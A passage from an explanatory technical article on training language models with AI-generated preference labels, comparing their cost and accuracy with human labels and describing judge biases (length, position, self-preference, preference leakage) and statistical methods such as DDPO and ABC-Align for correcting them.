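Lee and colleagues compared the judge's choices with existing human labels on 3,000 to 4,000 pairs for each of three tasks. With the best prompt for each task, the judge agreed with people on 78.0% of pairs when choosing the better summary, 69.1% when choosing the more helpful answer and 72.1% when choosing the less harmful answer.

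Having the AI judge reason before choosing usually raised its agreement with human labels by a percentage point or two. Worked examples helped only with harmlessness, and eight of them lowered agreement on summaries from 77.4% to 69.8%. Sampling 16 explanations and averaging the verdicts also lowered agreement. The judge's size mattered more than any of these choices. On summaries, agreement was 78.0% for the large PaLM 2 model, 73.8% for the small one and 62.7% for the extra-small one.

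The team notes that human labellers agreed with each other on 73–77% of these summary comparisons, which makes the judge's 78% look like human-level performance. But they tested the judge only on pairs where the human labeller was highly confident. If the human figure also includes close calls, the comparison overstates how well the judge performs relative to humans.

### Principles, separate scores and direct rewards

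Other methods keep the basic procedure but change what the judge assesses. Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022), the first project to train a chatbot with AI labels, gave the judge written principles about harmful behaviour and asked which response fitted them better. To change the standard, a developer could edit a sentence instead of retraining a group of labellers. People still labelled responses for helpfulness, and the reward model learned from both kinds of label. The policy had also been trained on answers it had revised to fit the principles. As Lee and colleagues point out, the project did not compare AI labels with human labels for the same job, so its success could not show whether AI labels can replace human ones.

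In UltraFeedback (2023), GPT-4 scored each response separately for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Developers can average these scores to create preference pairs, but the labels then depend on how much weight each quality gets. Suppose response A gets 5, 3, 5 and 5 on the four qualities, and response B gets 4, 5, 4 and 4. With equal weights, A wins by 4.5 to 4.25, although it is much less truthful. If truthfulness counts double, B wins by 4.4 to 4.2.

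A developer can also drop the preference dataset and have the judge score responses during reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues asked the judge to rate each new response from 1 to 10 and took the average of the ten scores, weighted by their probabilities:

$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i \mid y,x)$$

If the judge assigns probabilities of 20% to 6, 50% to 7 and 30% to 8, the score is 7.1. The team then rescaled the scores to run from −1 to 1 and used them as the reward.

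Direct scoring avoids stale data because the judge scores the policy's current outputs, but the developer has to run the judge on every sample. In 60% of comparisons, or 56% after a correction for length, human evaluators preferred summaries from a policy scored directly by an extra-small judge to those from a policy trained on the same judge's preference labels. The policy still learns only the qualities the judge can recognise, so better coverage of its outputs does not make up for poor judgement.

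### Human and AI labels on the same pairs

The main experiment by Lee and colleagues is an unusually clean comparison of human and AI labels, because it uses the same responses and the same number of labels for both. They took about 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, and more than 40,000 pairs from each of the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of HH-RLHF. They trained one reward model on the original human labels and another on labels from the large PaLM 2 model. Then they used each reward model to train an extra-small PaLM 2 policy with reinforcement learning.

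Human evaluators compared the two resulting policies with each other and with the fine-tuned model they both started from. The figures in brackets are estimates of what the results would have been if the responses had been equally long.

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels preferred to the starting model | 71% (59%) | 63% (61%) |
| Human labels preferred to the starting model | 73% (61%) | 64% (61%) |
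| AI labels preferred to human labels | 50% (47%) | 52% (50%) |

In the uncorrected figures, no difference between AI and human labels was statistically significant. For harmlessness, evaluators judged each response on its own and rated 88% harmless after training with AI labels, 76% after training with human labels and 64% before reinforcement learning. This measure does not penalize a policy for refusing too often, so it does not show which policy was more useful.

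The policies were equally popular even though the reward models trained on AI labels were worse at predicting human choices. On new pairs with human labels, these models were right 74.2% of the time for summaries and 67.8% for helpfulness, compared with 79.3% and 76.0% for those trained on human labels. One possible reason is that part of what they failed to predict was noise or habit in a particular group of labellers.

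The team also tried training on both sets of labels together for summaries. This did no better than human labels alone.

### What a small gain in agreement is worth

Lee and colleagues tested whether better labels produce a better policy by training two summarising policies with different instructions to the judge. The labels agreed with people 76.1% of the time with short instructions and 78.0% with detailed instructions with reasoning. Evaluators preferred the policy trained on the second set of labels 59% of the time, a large improvement for a 1.9-point increase in agreement.

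The correction for length reduces the 59% to 55%, and other results from the same paper cast doubt on whether agreement was the cause. The reward model trained on the less accurate labels predicted human choices better, at 77.9% against 74.2%. When the team used the extra-small judge, which agreed with people on only 62.7% of pairs, the resulting policy beat the starting model 68% of the time. The large judge's policy beat it 71% of the time, but the difference was not statistically significant, and both rates fell to 59% after the correction for length.

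If a 15-point loss does so little damage, a 1.9-point gain is unlikely to explain a 59% win rate. The longer instructions may have led the judge to reward different qualities that evaluators happened to like. Lee and colleagues caution that two policies are too few for a general conclusion.

The extra-small judge may have succeeded because many of its mistakes were close to random and averaged out over 92,000 pairs.

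### The price of an AI label

Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label for a pair of summaries cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67. Their AI figure uses GPT-4's prices in 2023, at 830 tokens of input and 61 of output for each of the two orders:

$$2 \times \left(830 \times \frac{\$0.03}{1000} + 61 \times \frac{\$0.06}{1000}\right) \approx \$0.057$$

The figure for human labelling comes from Google Cloud's price for text classification, about $0.11 per 50 words, applied to 304 words. It leaves out the cost of training labellers and is well below the $2.50 in wages for a ten-minute judgement at $15 an hour. The difference in price between human and AI labels would be larger for more careful human work.

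At the team's prices, $10,000 buys about 15,000 human labels or 175,000 AI labels. If the benefit of labels grows roughly with the logarithm of their number, as in Aouad and colleagues' experiment, and the AI labels are as good as the human ones, the larger set provides about 26% more benefit. That gain is useful, but much smaller than the twelvefold difference in price.

In *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at Tencent report a much wider gap. They used gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to label nine responses to each prompt, at ¥0.32 per prompt. Three human annotators would have cost ¥6.3 per pair of responses. The paper puts this at approximately ¥150 per prompt, but nine responses make 36 pairs, which would have cost ¥226.8, about 700 times as much as the AI labels. With one annotator per pair, human labels would still have cost more than 200 times as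 much.

### Where the judge did little better than chance

The Tencent team's cheap labels were often wrong. Li and colleagues had people check 500 pairs from each main type of prompt, leaving out ties.

| Type of prompt | Judge alone | Judge with reference answers |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions | 78.1% | – |
| Mathematics | 55.6% | 80.0% |
| Multiple choice | 48.1% | 82.2% |
| Other tasks, such as reasoning and summaries | 56.6% | – |

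On mathematics and multiple-choice questions, the judge tended to give higher scores to detailed, well-presented answers, whether or not they were right. More labels would not have solved this, because a consistent preference for polished wrong answers does not average out. If the judge's errors on mathematics had been random, about 80 times as many labels would have made up for its 55.6% accuracy, and that many might be affordable at these prices. On multiple choice, the labels contained no usable information about which answer people would call better.

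The effect on the policy was easy to miss from pairwise comparisons alone. The team started from a 13-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2. Human evaluators compared pairs of responses and also marked each response as satisfactory or not. After training on the judge's labels, the policy won 58.1% of comparisons with the starting model, but the share of satisfactory responses fell from 62.9% to 58.3%. In one example, when the user asked for the next line of a classical Chinese poem, the trained model added a long commentary that was partly wrong.

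Most of the wins came from better presentation of answers that were already satisfactory. Lee and colleagues measured only preferences on summaries and helpful dialogue, so they could have missed a decline of this kind.

The fix was to give the judge a reference answer for each mathematics and multiple-choice problem. The judge first checked whether each response was correct. A correct response always beat an incorrect one, two incorrect responses tied, and the judge compared reasoning only when both responses were correct. The new policy, which also had extra training on harmful prompts, won 56.9% of comparisons, and 65.0% of its responses were satisfactory.

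The test had only 240 prompts, so the fall from 62.9% to 58.3% is a difference of 11 responses, and the rise to 65.0% is a difference of 5. The share of satisfactory mathematics answers also stayed at 25% with better mathematics labels. However, a larger set of tests supports the decline. After 360 training steps, the average score on four standard benchmarks had fallen from 47.3 to 39.4 with the judge's own labels but had not changed with the improved ones.

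These accuracy figures are for a judge from 2023 and are weak evidence of how current models perform on the same tasks. By 2025, reward model developers at Skywork AI, a Chinese company, had found language models more efficient and reliable than their human annotators for mathematics and code.

### The stronger-judge objection

A policy can improve after training on AI labels simply because the judge is a better model than the one that wrote its earlier training examples. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, argue that this explained almost all the improvement in popular open models.

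Developers of these models usually fine-tuned them on GPT-3.5's answers, then used GPT-4 to label preference pairs. To separate the two effects, the researchers trained several open models, including versions of Llama and Mistral, in two ways on the same prompts. In the usual method, they fine-tuned a model on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts and ran DPO with GPT-4's labels on the rest. In the alternative, they fine-tuned it on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts and used no preference labels.

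For most models, the usual method raised the win rate on AlpacaEval by more than 10 percentage points over fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers alone. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers worked as well or better for every model, and adding GPT-4's preference labels after that brought no significant further improvement. The same pattern held when Claude provided both the answers and the preference labels.

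The test favoured AI labels because GPT-4, with the same prompt, both labelled the training pairs and judged the final results. A policy trained on GPT-4's preferences should have had an advantage when GPT-4 was the judge.

The objection concerns whether AI labels add anything to imitation. It does not imply that they are worse than human labels, and the head-to-head result from Lee and colleagues still holds because both of their policies started from the same fine-tuned model. Sharma, Keh and colleagues also warn against applying their finding to human feedback. People find it easier to compare answers than to write them, whereas a language model can often write an answer with less computation than it needs to read and compare two.

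A stronger judge can't explain every gain either. In one of the direct-scoring experiments by Lee and colleagues, the judge and the starting policy were exactly the same model, yet evaluators still preferred the trained policy's helpful answers 66% of the time. The delta-learning pairs improved a model without any judge.

The objection matters most to a developer who can copy answers from a much better model. A company training the best model available has no better model to copy, so it has to rely on comparisons made by its own models or labellers.

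### Using human labels to guide AI labels

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a Skywork AI project, shows how to combine human and AI labels on a large scale. The developers gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and used 26 million of them to train reward models. Nearly all the pairs contained text written by language models. Most of the work was deciding which existing labels to trust, rather than relabeling all 40 million pairs.

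**The stage with people.** Annotators checked a small set of pairs under strict rules. They could use search engines and language models, for example to run code, but had to make the final judgement themselves. The developers then repeated a cycle eight times:

1. They trained a reward model on AI-labelled pairs and tested it on the human-checked ones.
2. They looked for new pairs similar to those the reward model had got wrong or was unsure about. A wrong prediction brought in eight similar pairs, and a correct one made with 90% confidence brought in one.
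3. Several language models labelled the new pairs. Each prompt included similar pairs that people had already checked, as examples to follow.

This stage covered about a million pairs.

In the automatic stage, the developers processed the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human labellers. They kept a pair's original label whenever the best reward model agreed with it, and sent the other pairs to the language models. They also used a separate reward model, trained only on human-checked pairs, as a second filter.

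The developers used an earlier collection of 16 million preference pairs to compare the effects of quantity and curation. A reward model trained with 12 million additional uncurated pairs was no better than one trained on the original seed data. Adding curated pairs steadily raised the score, and about 290,000 of them were enough for an 8-billion-parameter reward model to beat the best earlier open one, which had 70 billion parameters.

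In a smaller experiment on the first cycle, filtering the new pairs with language models and no human guidance raised the average benchmark score by only 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-checked pairs increased their gain by 0.9 points.

However, the "human curation" here relied heavily on tools. In another experiment, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the reward model's score only slightly, from 71.0 to 71.4. The score reached 72.1 when they also had an AI-written guide to what mattered in each pair, and 74.2 when they could use search engines and language models as well. Most of the benefit therefore came from helping people check the answers.

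The developers also relabelled the human-checked pairs in different ways and measured how often the new labels matched the originals.

| Who supplied the new labels | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language-model tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar checked pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

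The original labels came from people who could consult language models, so these figures may favour methods that also use such models. Language models working alone still did worst, especially on matters of taste.

The project's human labelling was fairly cheap. Liu, Zeng and colleagues put the cost at $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, and annotators labelled 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months. That comes to roughly 80,000 to 120,000 pairs for a total of $8,000 to $84,000, not counting the time of researchers who labelled without pay.

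The reward models also helped to train better policies. Reinforcement learning with the best of them raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score on four benchmarks from 33.2 to 40.9, while the better of two earlier Skywork reward models raised it to 34.4. The developers conclude that their success depended heavily on human annotation, but add that they could not afford to run the strongest reasoning models on the whole collection. Better AI judges might reduce the need for human annotators.

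### Human and AI datasets side by side

Liu, Zeng and colleagues also trained a separate reward model on each of dozens of public datasets, which allows a rough comparison between human and AI labels.

| Dataset | Labels | Predicting Arena users' votes | Identifying correct answers | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 64.4 | 61.8 | 68.8 |
| HelpSteer3 | Paid annotators | 65.5 | 59.6 | 68.2 |
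| Arena, 100,000 votes | Unpaid users | 69.4 | 60.3 | 61.7 |

UltraFeedback and HelpSteer3 gave nearly the same average. The Arena votes best predicted other Arena votes but did by far the worst overall. The datasets differ in size, prompts and responses as well as labels, so the table cannot isolate the effect of using AI. It does show that human labels have no automatic advantage, even for predicting human choices, where the annotators' labels beat GPT-4's by only 1.1 points.

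### Dividing a fixed budget between people and models

Several papers from 2026 explore ways to supplement a small number of human labels with AI ones. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) compares two uses of the same 500 labelled pairs from HH-RLHF. One model trained on them directly with DPO. For the other, the researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, on the 500 pairs and used it to label 50,000 more for training. In the table, comparisons that neither side won were ties.

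| Model trained | Parameters | Won with the 500 original labels | Won with the probe's labels | Probe's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 0.6 billion | 30.4% | 27.6% | −2.8 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 30.4% | 33.8% | +3.4 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 30.2% | 41.2% | +11.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 37.6% | 38.0% | +0.4 |
| Qwen 3 | 14 billion | 28.6% | 47.0% | +18.4 |

The benefit was clear for two of the five models, small or absent for the others, and largest for the biggest model. One would expect this if labels mainly direct a pretrained model to standards it has already learned. The probe doesn't answer questions as a usual judge does, and it has to be trained on human labels. The experiment compares two ways of using the same amount of human effort and does not test human labels against an equally expensive set of AI labels.

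A developer can also choose which pairs people should label and leave the rest to an AI judge. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) does this for groups with different preferences, then trains a policy with DPO on both the human labels and the judge's probabilities. It describes an earlier method, HyPER (Miranda and colleagues, 2025), which predicts how well a reward model would perform with different mixtures of human and AI labels and uses those predictions to decide whether a person or a model labels each pair. Miranda and colleagues tested HyPER on reward models and best-of-n sampling, but not on policies trained with DPO or reinforcement learning.

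All such methods need some way to tell where a judge's preferences differ from people's. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias in AI labels as this difference. If a judge agrees with people on open questions but prefers polished wrong answers in mathematics, human labels are far more useful on the mathematics problems, provided the labelers can do the mathematics.

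## The errors AI labels carry and how human labels correct them

A majority vote among several people removes much of their random error. Running one AI judge five times helps much less, because the same model with the same prompt tends to repeat its mistakes. If it consistently picks the worse response in 20% of pairs, it will still be wrong about those pairs after five votes.

Labels from a single AI judge tend to contain less noise but more bias than human labels. Suppose people prefer the longer of two answers in 58% of pairs, while the judge picks it in 70%. A developer using 10,000 AI labels would estimate that people prefer the longer answer in about 70% of pairs, with a standard error of about 0.5 points. A million labels would shrink the standard error to about 0.05 points, but the estimate would still be about 12 points too high.

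The error carries over into the trained policy. If a policy starts out giving long and short answers equally often, training at β = 0.5 would raise the share of long answers to 66% with people's preferences and to 84% with the judge's.

### Position and length

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, measured twelve biases in 18 judges. They took human-labelled pairs of responses from HelpSteer3-Preference and changed something that should not affect the verdict. To test for length bias, they had a language model make the preferred response less wordy and the rejected one wordier. To test for position bias, they moved the preferred response from first place to second. They then counted how many of a judge's correct verdicts became wrong.

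| Judge | Length | Position | All biases tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66.0% | 52.8% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2% | 45.8% | 22.2% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 9.1% | 12.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0% | 25.4% | 12.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 9.6% | 10.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B, Llama) | 15.5% | – | 11.4% |

The Skywork reward model scores one response at a time, so the order of the responses can't affect its scores. All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

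The rates come from pairs built to mislead, so ordinary data should produce fewer errors. They also mix bias with noise. A judge that is inconsistent on close pairs will change some verdicts after any edit, but random changes should correct about as many verdicts as they make wrong. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the edits made 1,087 verdicts wrong and corrected 118, so most of the changes went in one direction. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they made 384 wrong and corrected 291, a net loss of 93 out of 4,504. Most of Claude's 10.2% rate is therefore noise, and the net effect of the biases is about 2 points.

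Some open models are far more sensitive to order. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested judges from four model families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) on every pair of responses in both orders. The judge picked a different winner after the swap in 55.4% of cases. Guessing would give 50%, so the order itself was deciding many verdicts. The judges picked whichever response came first 77.8% of the time.

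Averaging the two orders cancels this bias, but when a judge gives plain verdicts, every pair whose verdict reverses with the order becomes a tie. This discards any information the judgments held about the quality of those two responses. In this experiment, the developer would have to run the judge twice on every pair and would get a usable label for fewer than half of the pairs.

### Favouring familiar text

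Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, is harder to measure because those answers may really be better. One solution is to compare how different judges rank the same answer. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) did this with answers to medical questions and found that every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did, even when the judge was a model whose answers rarely came first. Telling the judges which model had written each answer changed the effect only slightly, so hiding the names is a weak safeguard. Removing the scoring rubric did not weaken the effect. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that handle images as well as text and found self-preference in all of them. It was relatively strong in Gemini 2.5 Pro and low in GPT-4o.

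AI judges also favor answers from other models in their own family. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, each judge saw answers from its own family but never its own answers. When the team compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, the Qwen and Yi judges each favored their own family by 7.6 points. The Yi judge, for example, gave Yi's answers 49.7% of its support, while the other three judges gave them 42.1% on average. Across all four families, the bias averaged 6.7 points. A simpler comparison, of how each judge treated its own family and other families, suggested a bias of 16 points for the Qwen judge and none for the Yi judge, but most of that difference arose because Qwen wrote better answers than Yi.

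Familiarity may explain much of the judges' preference for answers from their own model family. On average, the judges assigned about twice the probability to tokens in same-family answers as to tokens in answers from other families. Adjusting for this difference reduced the family effect by 61%, though the researchers caution that this association does not prove causation. If familiarity is the cause, labels from one judge will pull a policy towards that judge's way of writing, whatever users prefer. Judges from several families would partly offset each other, but the developer's choice of judges still matters, since changing the panel's make-up altered 18.5% of the outcomes.

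### Preference leakage

An AI judge can also give inflated scores to a model trained on data from a model related to the judge. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives this inflation its name. The judge and the model that generated the data are related if they are the same model, if one was fine-tuned from the other or trained on its outputs, or if both belong to the same family.

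To test the first case, the team had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of a pretrained model, the "student", on each set of answers. They then had the three larger models judge the students against each other on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.

The leakage score measures how far a student's win rate under the judge that wrote its training data exceeds its average win rate under both judges. This excess is expressed as a percentage of that average, then averaged over the two students. If each judge preferred its own student 60% of the time, each student's average win rate would be 50%, and the score would be 20%.

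| Models that wrote the data and judged | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

A score of 28% would result if each judge preferred its own student 64% of the time. The scores near zero for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 are harder to explain. Perhaps these two models rate similar answers highly, so their students are too alike for either judge to favour its own. In further tests, leakage grew with the share of AI-written answers in the training data, and the smallest students had the highest scores. The researchers suspect that small models mainly learn surface features such as formatting.

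These students learned by imitation, so the main experiment does not measure leakage through preference labels. But a similar problem can arise when a judge labels responses from a pool of models that includes one related to it. If the same judge then evaluates the trained policy, the developer will mistake the bias for an improvement. Sharma, Keh and colleagues' comparison of AI feedback with imitation had this weakness because it used GPT-4 both to label responses and to evaluate the trained policy.

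### Correcting an average with 500 human labels

Some remedies need no new human labels. Zhou and colleagues trained judges on extra pairs in which the rejected response has a misleading feature, such as padding or a confident tone, and report that this reduced the biases while largely preserving accuracy. Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, compress a judge's scores and add random noise, so that a known disturbance, such as reformatting, rarely changes the scores by more than a set amount. This limits the harm a bias can do, but it does not show which response people prefer. Both methods also work only if the developer can measure the bias or produce examples of it.

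A small human-labelled sample can reveal errors that nobody thought to test for. In the example above, the judge prefers the longer answer in 70% of 10,000 pairs. Suppose people check 500 other pairs from the same source. On those pairs the judge prefers the longer answer 70% of the time, and people 58%. The difference estimates the judge's bias, and subtracting it from the large sample gives

$$70\% - (70\% - 58\%) = 58\%$$

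The human labels alone give the same 58%, so the AI labels are worth having only if they make the estimate more precise. How precise it is depends on how often the judge and the people disagree about individual pairs. Suppose they disagree on 20% of them. Of the 500 pairs, there are then 80 where only the judge preferred the longer answer and 20 where only the people did. Scoring these as +1 and −1, and every agreement as 0, gives an average of 0.12 and a variance of $0.20 - 0.12^2 = 0.186$. The corrected estimate has a standard error of

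$$\sqrt{\frac{0.186}{500} + \frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{10{,}000}} \approx 2.0 \text{ points}$$

The human labels alone have a standard error of $\sqrt{0.58 \times 0.42/500}$, or 2.2 points. Adding ten thousand AI labels reduces the standard error as much as adding about 120 human labels would. In the next table, the bias stays at 12 points and the disagreement varies.

| Pairs on which judge and people disagree | Standard error after correction | Equivalent number of human labels |
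|---|---|---|
| 12% (the least possible) | 1.5 points | 1,050 |
| 20% | 2.0 points | 620 |
| 25% | 2.2 points | 495 |
| 30% | 2.4 points | 410 |

At 30% disagreement, the developer would do better to ignore the AI labels. Weighting the correction avoids this loss. *ABC-Align* describes a family of estimates that start from the human share and add λ times the difference between the judge's share in the large sample and its share in the small one. A λ of 0 ignores the judge, and a λ of 1 gives the correction above. With 20% disagreement, the best λ is about 0.6, which lowers the standard error to 1.8 points, the same as 750 human labels would give. With unlimited AI labels, the estimate would still be only as precise as one from about 770 human labels, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the 500 pairs that people checked.

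Feuer and colleagues cite earlier work on evaluating models with AI judges. It found that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, correcting the judge's bias can at most halve the number of trusted labels needed. A similar limit may apply to training, though it need not be exactly the same.

### The same correction in the DPO loss

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* builds this subtraction into DPO. Its method, Debiased Direct Preference Optimization or DDPO, uses $N$ pairs with AI labels and a smaller set of $n$ pairs with both human and AI labels. Writing $\ell_i$ for the ordinary DPO loss on pair $i$, the new loss is

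$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{AI set}} \ell_i(\text{AI label}) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{human set}} w_i\,\big[\ell_i(\text{AI label}) - \ell_i(\text{human label})\big]$$

The first part is the plain DPO loss on the AI labels. The second estimates how far that loss is from the one human labels would have given.

If the AI and human labels for a pair agree, the bracket is zero and the pair adds nothing to the correction. If they disagree, let $s$ be the model's implied reward gap in favour of the response that people chose. Reversing the human label adds $s$ to the DPO loss, so the bracket equals $s$. Subtracting it lowers the loss as $s$ grows, which pushes the model to widen the gap. If the judge errs mostly by overrating length, the pairs with disagreeing labels will mostly push the model towards shorter answers.

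Like the corrected loss for random label flips, this loss has no lower bound, so a large network could keep reducing it by becoming more confident about the few pairs where people disagreed with the AI judge.

The weight $w_i$ matters when the AI-labelled and human-labelled sets contain different kinds of responses. It is the probability of the pair's two responses under the model that wrote the AI-labelled data, divided by their probability under the model that wrote the human-labelled data. If both responses are twice as likely under the first model, the pair counts four times as much. Weights for long responses can become extreme. If each response has 200 tokens and the first model gives every token 1.01 times the probability that the second does, the weight is $1.01^{400}$, or about 54. One pair can then outweigh dozens of others. A developer can avoid this problem by having people check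 a random sample of the AI-labelled pairs, which makes every weight 1.

**The guarantee.** The trained policy's reward falls short of the best policy's by at most a constant times

$$\frac{1}{\beta\epsilon}\left(\sqrt{\frac{v}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{v\,\nu}{n}} + \sqrt{\nu}\,\lVert \hat w - w\rVert\right)$$

Here ν is the rate at which the judge and people disagree, $v$ measures how complicated the set of possible policies is, and the last term covers errors in estimating the weights. Because ε must be smaller than the reference policy's probability for any response, which is minuscule for long texts, the formula is useful mainly for showing which quantities matter. Disagreement multiplies the human-data term by √ν, so at ν = 0.2 each human label seems to be worth five. That is too optimistic for the length example, where 500 labels were worth only 620 because switching from human labels to differences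 between human and AI labels reduced the variance only from 0.24 to 0.19.

### How well DDPO worked

Most of the experiments simulated AI labels by randomly flipping 40% of the labels in human-labelled datasets of summaries and dialogue. The researchers then restored the true labels for a fifth of the pairs. They compared DDPO with ordinary DPO trained on the mixed labels and with DPO trained on the true labels for every pair. In one further test, Qwen3-1.7B supplied the AI labels and a larger model, Qwen3-30B, stood in for the human labellers. The win rates below are for answers sampled with little randomness.

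| Task | Source of errors | DPO, mixed labels | DDPO | DPO, all true labels | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Random flips | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% | 90% |
| Dialogue | Random flips | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% | 92% |
| Dialogue | Small judge model | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% | 60% |

The first two rows use random flips, which are noise, so they provide little evidence about correcting bias. The third row is a better test, and DDPO closed much less of the gap there. Even this test is easy in one respect, because both labellers are Qwen3 models and may share biases, which would not appear as disagreement. The larger model also judged the results.

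The comparison also lacks a model trained only on the trusted fifth of the labels. The two labellers agreed on only 62% of pairs in the third test, and with that much disagreement it would be better, going by the length example, to drop the AI labels altogether. DDPO clearly beats treating all labels as equally reliable, but these results do not show that the AI labels helped.

A second method in the same paper, Debiased Identity Preference Optimization (DIPO), does not rely on the Bradley–Terry assumption. It directly estimates how often people would prefer the policy's responses to the reference policy's. The judge compares fresh responses from both during training, and DIPO again uses the human-labelled set to estimate the judge's bias and subtract it. In a summarisation test, one model stood in for people and another, which agreed with it 78% of the time, acted as the judge. The win rate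 was 77.6% without correction and 79.0% with DIPO. Giving the trusted labels extra weight raised it to 82.4%, a larger gain than the correction had produced.

### Keeping some of the bias

DDPO aims to remove the judge's bias completely, which can cost more in noise than it gains in accuracy. *ABC-Align* accepts some bias when the judge is nearly right. At each training step, it computes the direction in which the model should change in three ways: from the human labels, from the AI labels on the same pairs, and from the AI labels on the large set. It then combines them with adjustable weights. The weight $a$ on the human labels controls the bias, and a share $1-a$ of the judge's bias remains. With plenty of AI labels, the best weight is

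$$a = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}$$

where $B$ is the size of the judge's bias and $S$ is the variance in the human labels that the AI labels cannot predict.

The formula also works for simple averages. In the length example, $B$ is 0.12 and $S$ is about 0.158, so $a$ is 0.98, and it is worth applying nearly the full correction. If the judge's bias were only 1 point and $S$ stayed the same, $a$ would be 0.24, and the typical error would fall from 1.8 points to about 1.0.

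The bias is hard to measure precisely. With 500 checked pairs and 20% disagreement, the estimate has a standard error of 1.9 points, so a developer can't easily tell a bias of 1 point from a bias of 3. If the bias were 3 points and the developer set $a$ to 0.24, 2.3 points of bias would remain, which is worse than the noise the method was meant to avoid. During training, the method estimates the bias and the variances from each batch and adjusts the weights accordingly.

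In a test of many fixed combinations of weights, those that removed all bias never produced the most accurate model. The adaptive method settled near the best combination whether the judge was unbiased or moderately biased. The developers report that it also beat earlier correction methods in larger experiments, including DPO training of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback.

### Choosing which pairs to label

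The human labels limit the precision of every correction, so it makes sense to concentrate them where the judge is least predictable. Suppose mathematics makes up 20% of the pairs, and the judge disagrees with people on 45% of the mathematics pairs and 10% of the rest, erring equally often in both directions. The most precise estimate of overall bias comes from checking each group in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its disagreements. Out of 500 checks, mathematics would then get about 173 instead of its proportional share of 100. The overall standard error falls only from 1.84 to 1.73 percentage points, but the standard error for mathematics falls from 6.7 to 5.1.

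The developer can also choose which pairs the judge labels. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* that careful selection can make bias worse. Suppose a judge overrates long answers about code and underrates long answers in casual conversation, so that its errors about length cancel on average. If a selection rule selects mostly code pairs because they score as most informative, the errors no longer cancel and the labels favor long answers.

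Their method treats a judge's preference as the sum of the reward that people assign and the judge's own deviation. If every pair that differs in quality also differs in length, and the judge is biased about length, no number of AI labels can separate the reward from the bias. Let ρ be the correlation across the chosen pairs between the feature people care about and the feature behind the judge's bias. In the simplest case, with one feature of each kind and no human labels, a fraction $1-\rho^2$ of the information remains. At a correlation of 0.9, that is 19%. The method looks for pairs that lower this correlation and gives priority to those that would affect the policy's choices.

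Du and colleagues tested it on 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena with verdicts from 17 judges. Each run combined 32 to 512 human labels with 256 to 1,024 AI labels. They measured regret, or how far the resulting policy would be from one based on a reward function they had fitted to a larger set of human votes.

| How the judge's pairs were chosen | Regret (thousandths) | Human votes predicted correctly |
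|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| For information, ignoring judge bias | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| For information, allowing for judge bias | 1.99 | 58.27% |

Allowing for bias reduced regret by 29% but hardly changed how well the method predicted votes. No language model was trained, so the practical benefit is unknown. The method also had to learn beforehand how the judges deviated, from 8,575 comparisons with both human and AI labels. These did not count towards the budget, although they far outnumber the 512 human labels in the largest run. In a simulation with too few of these earlier comparisons, the method did worse than the one that ignored bias.

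### Models that label their own outputs

In self-rewarding training, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2024, the policy and the judge are the same model. It writes several answers to each prompt, scores them, and trains on pairs made from the better and worse ones. The updated model then writes and scores the answers for the next round. The data are always on-policy and labeling requires only computation, but the model trains on labels that carry its own biases.

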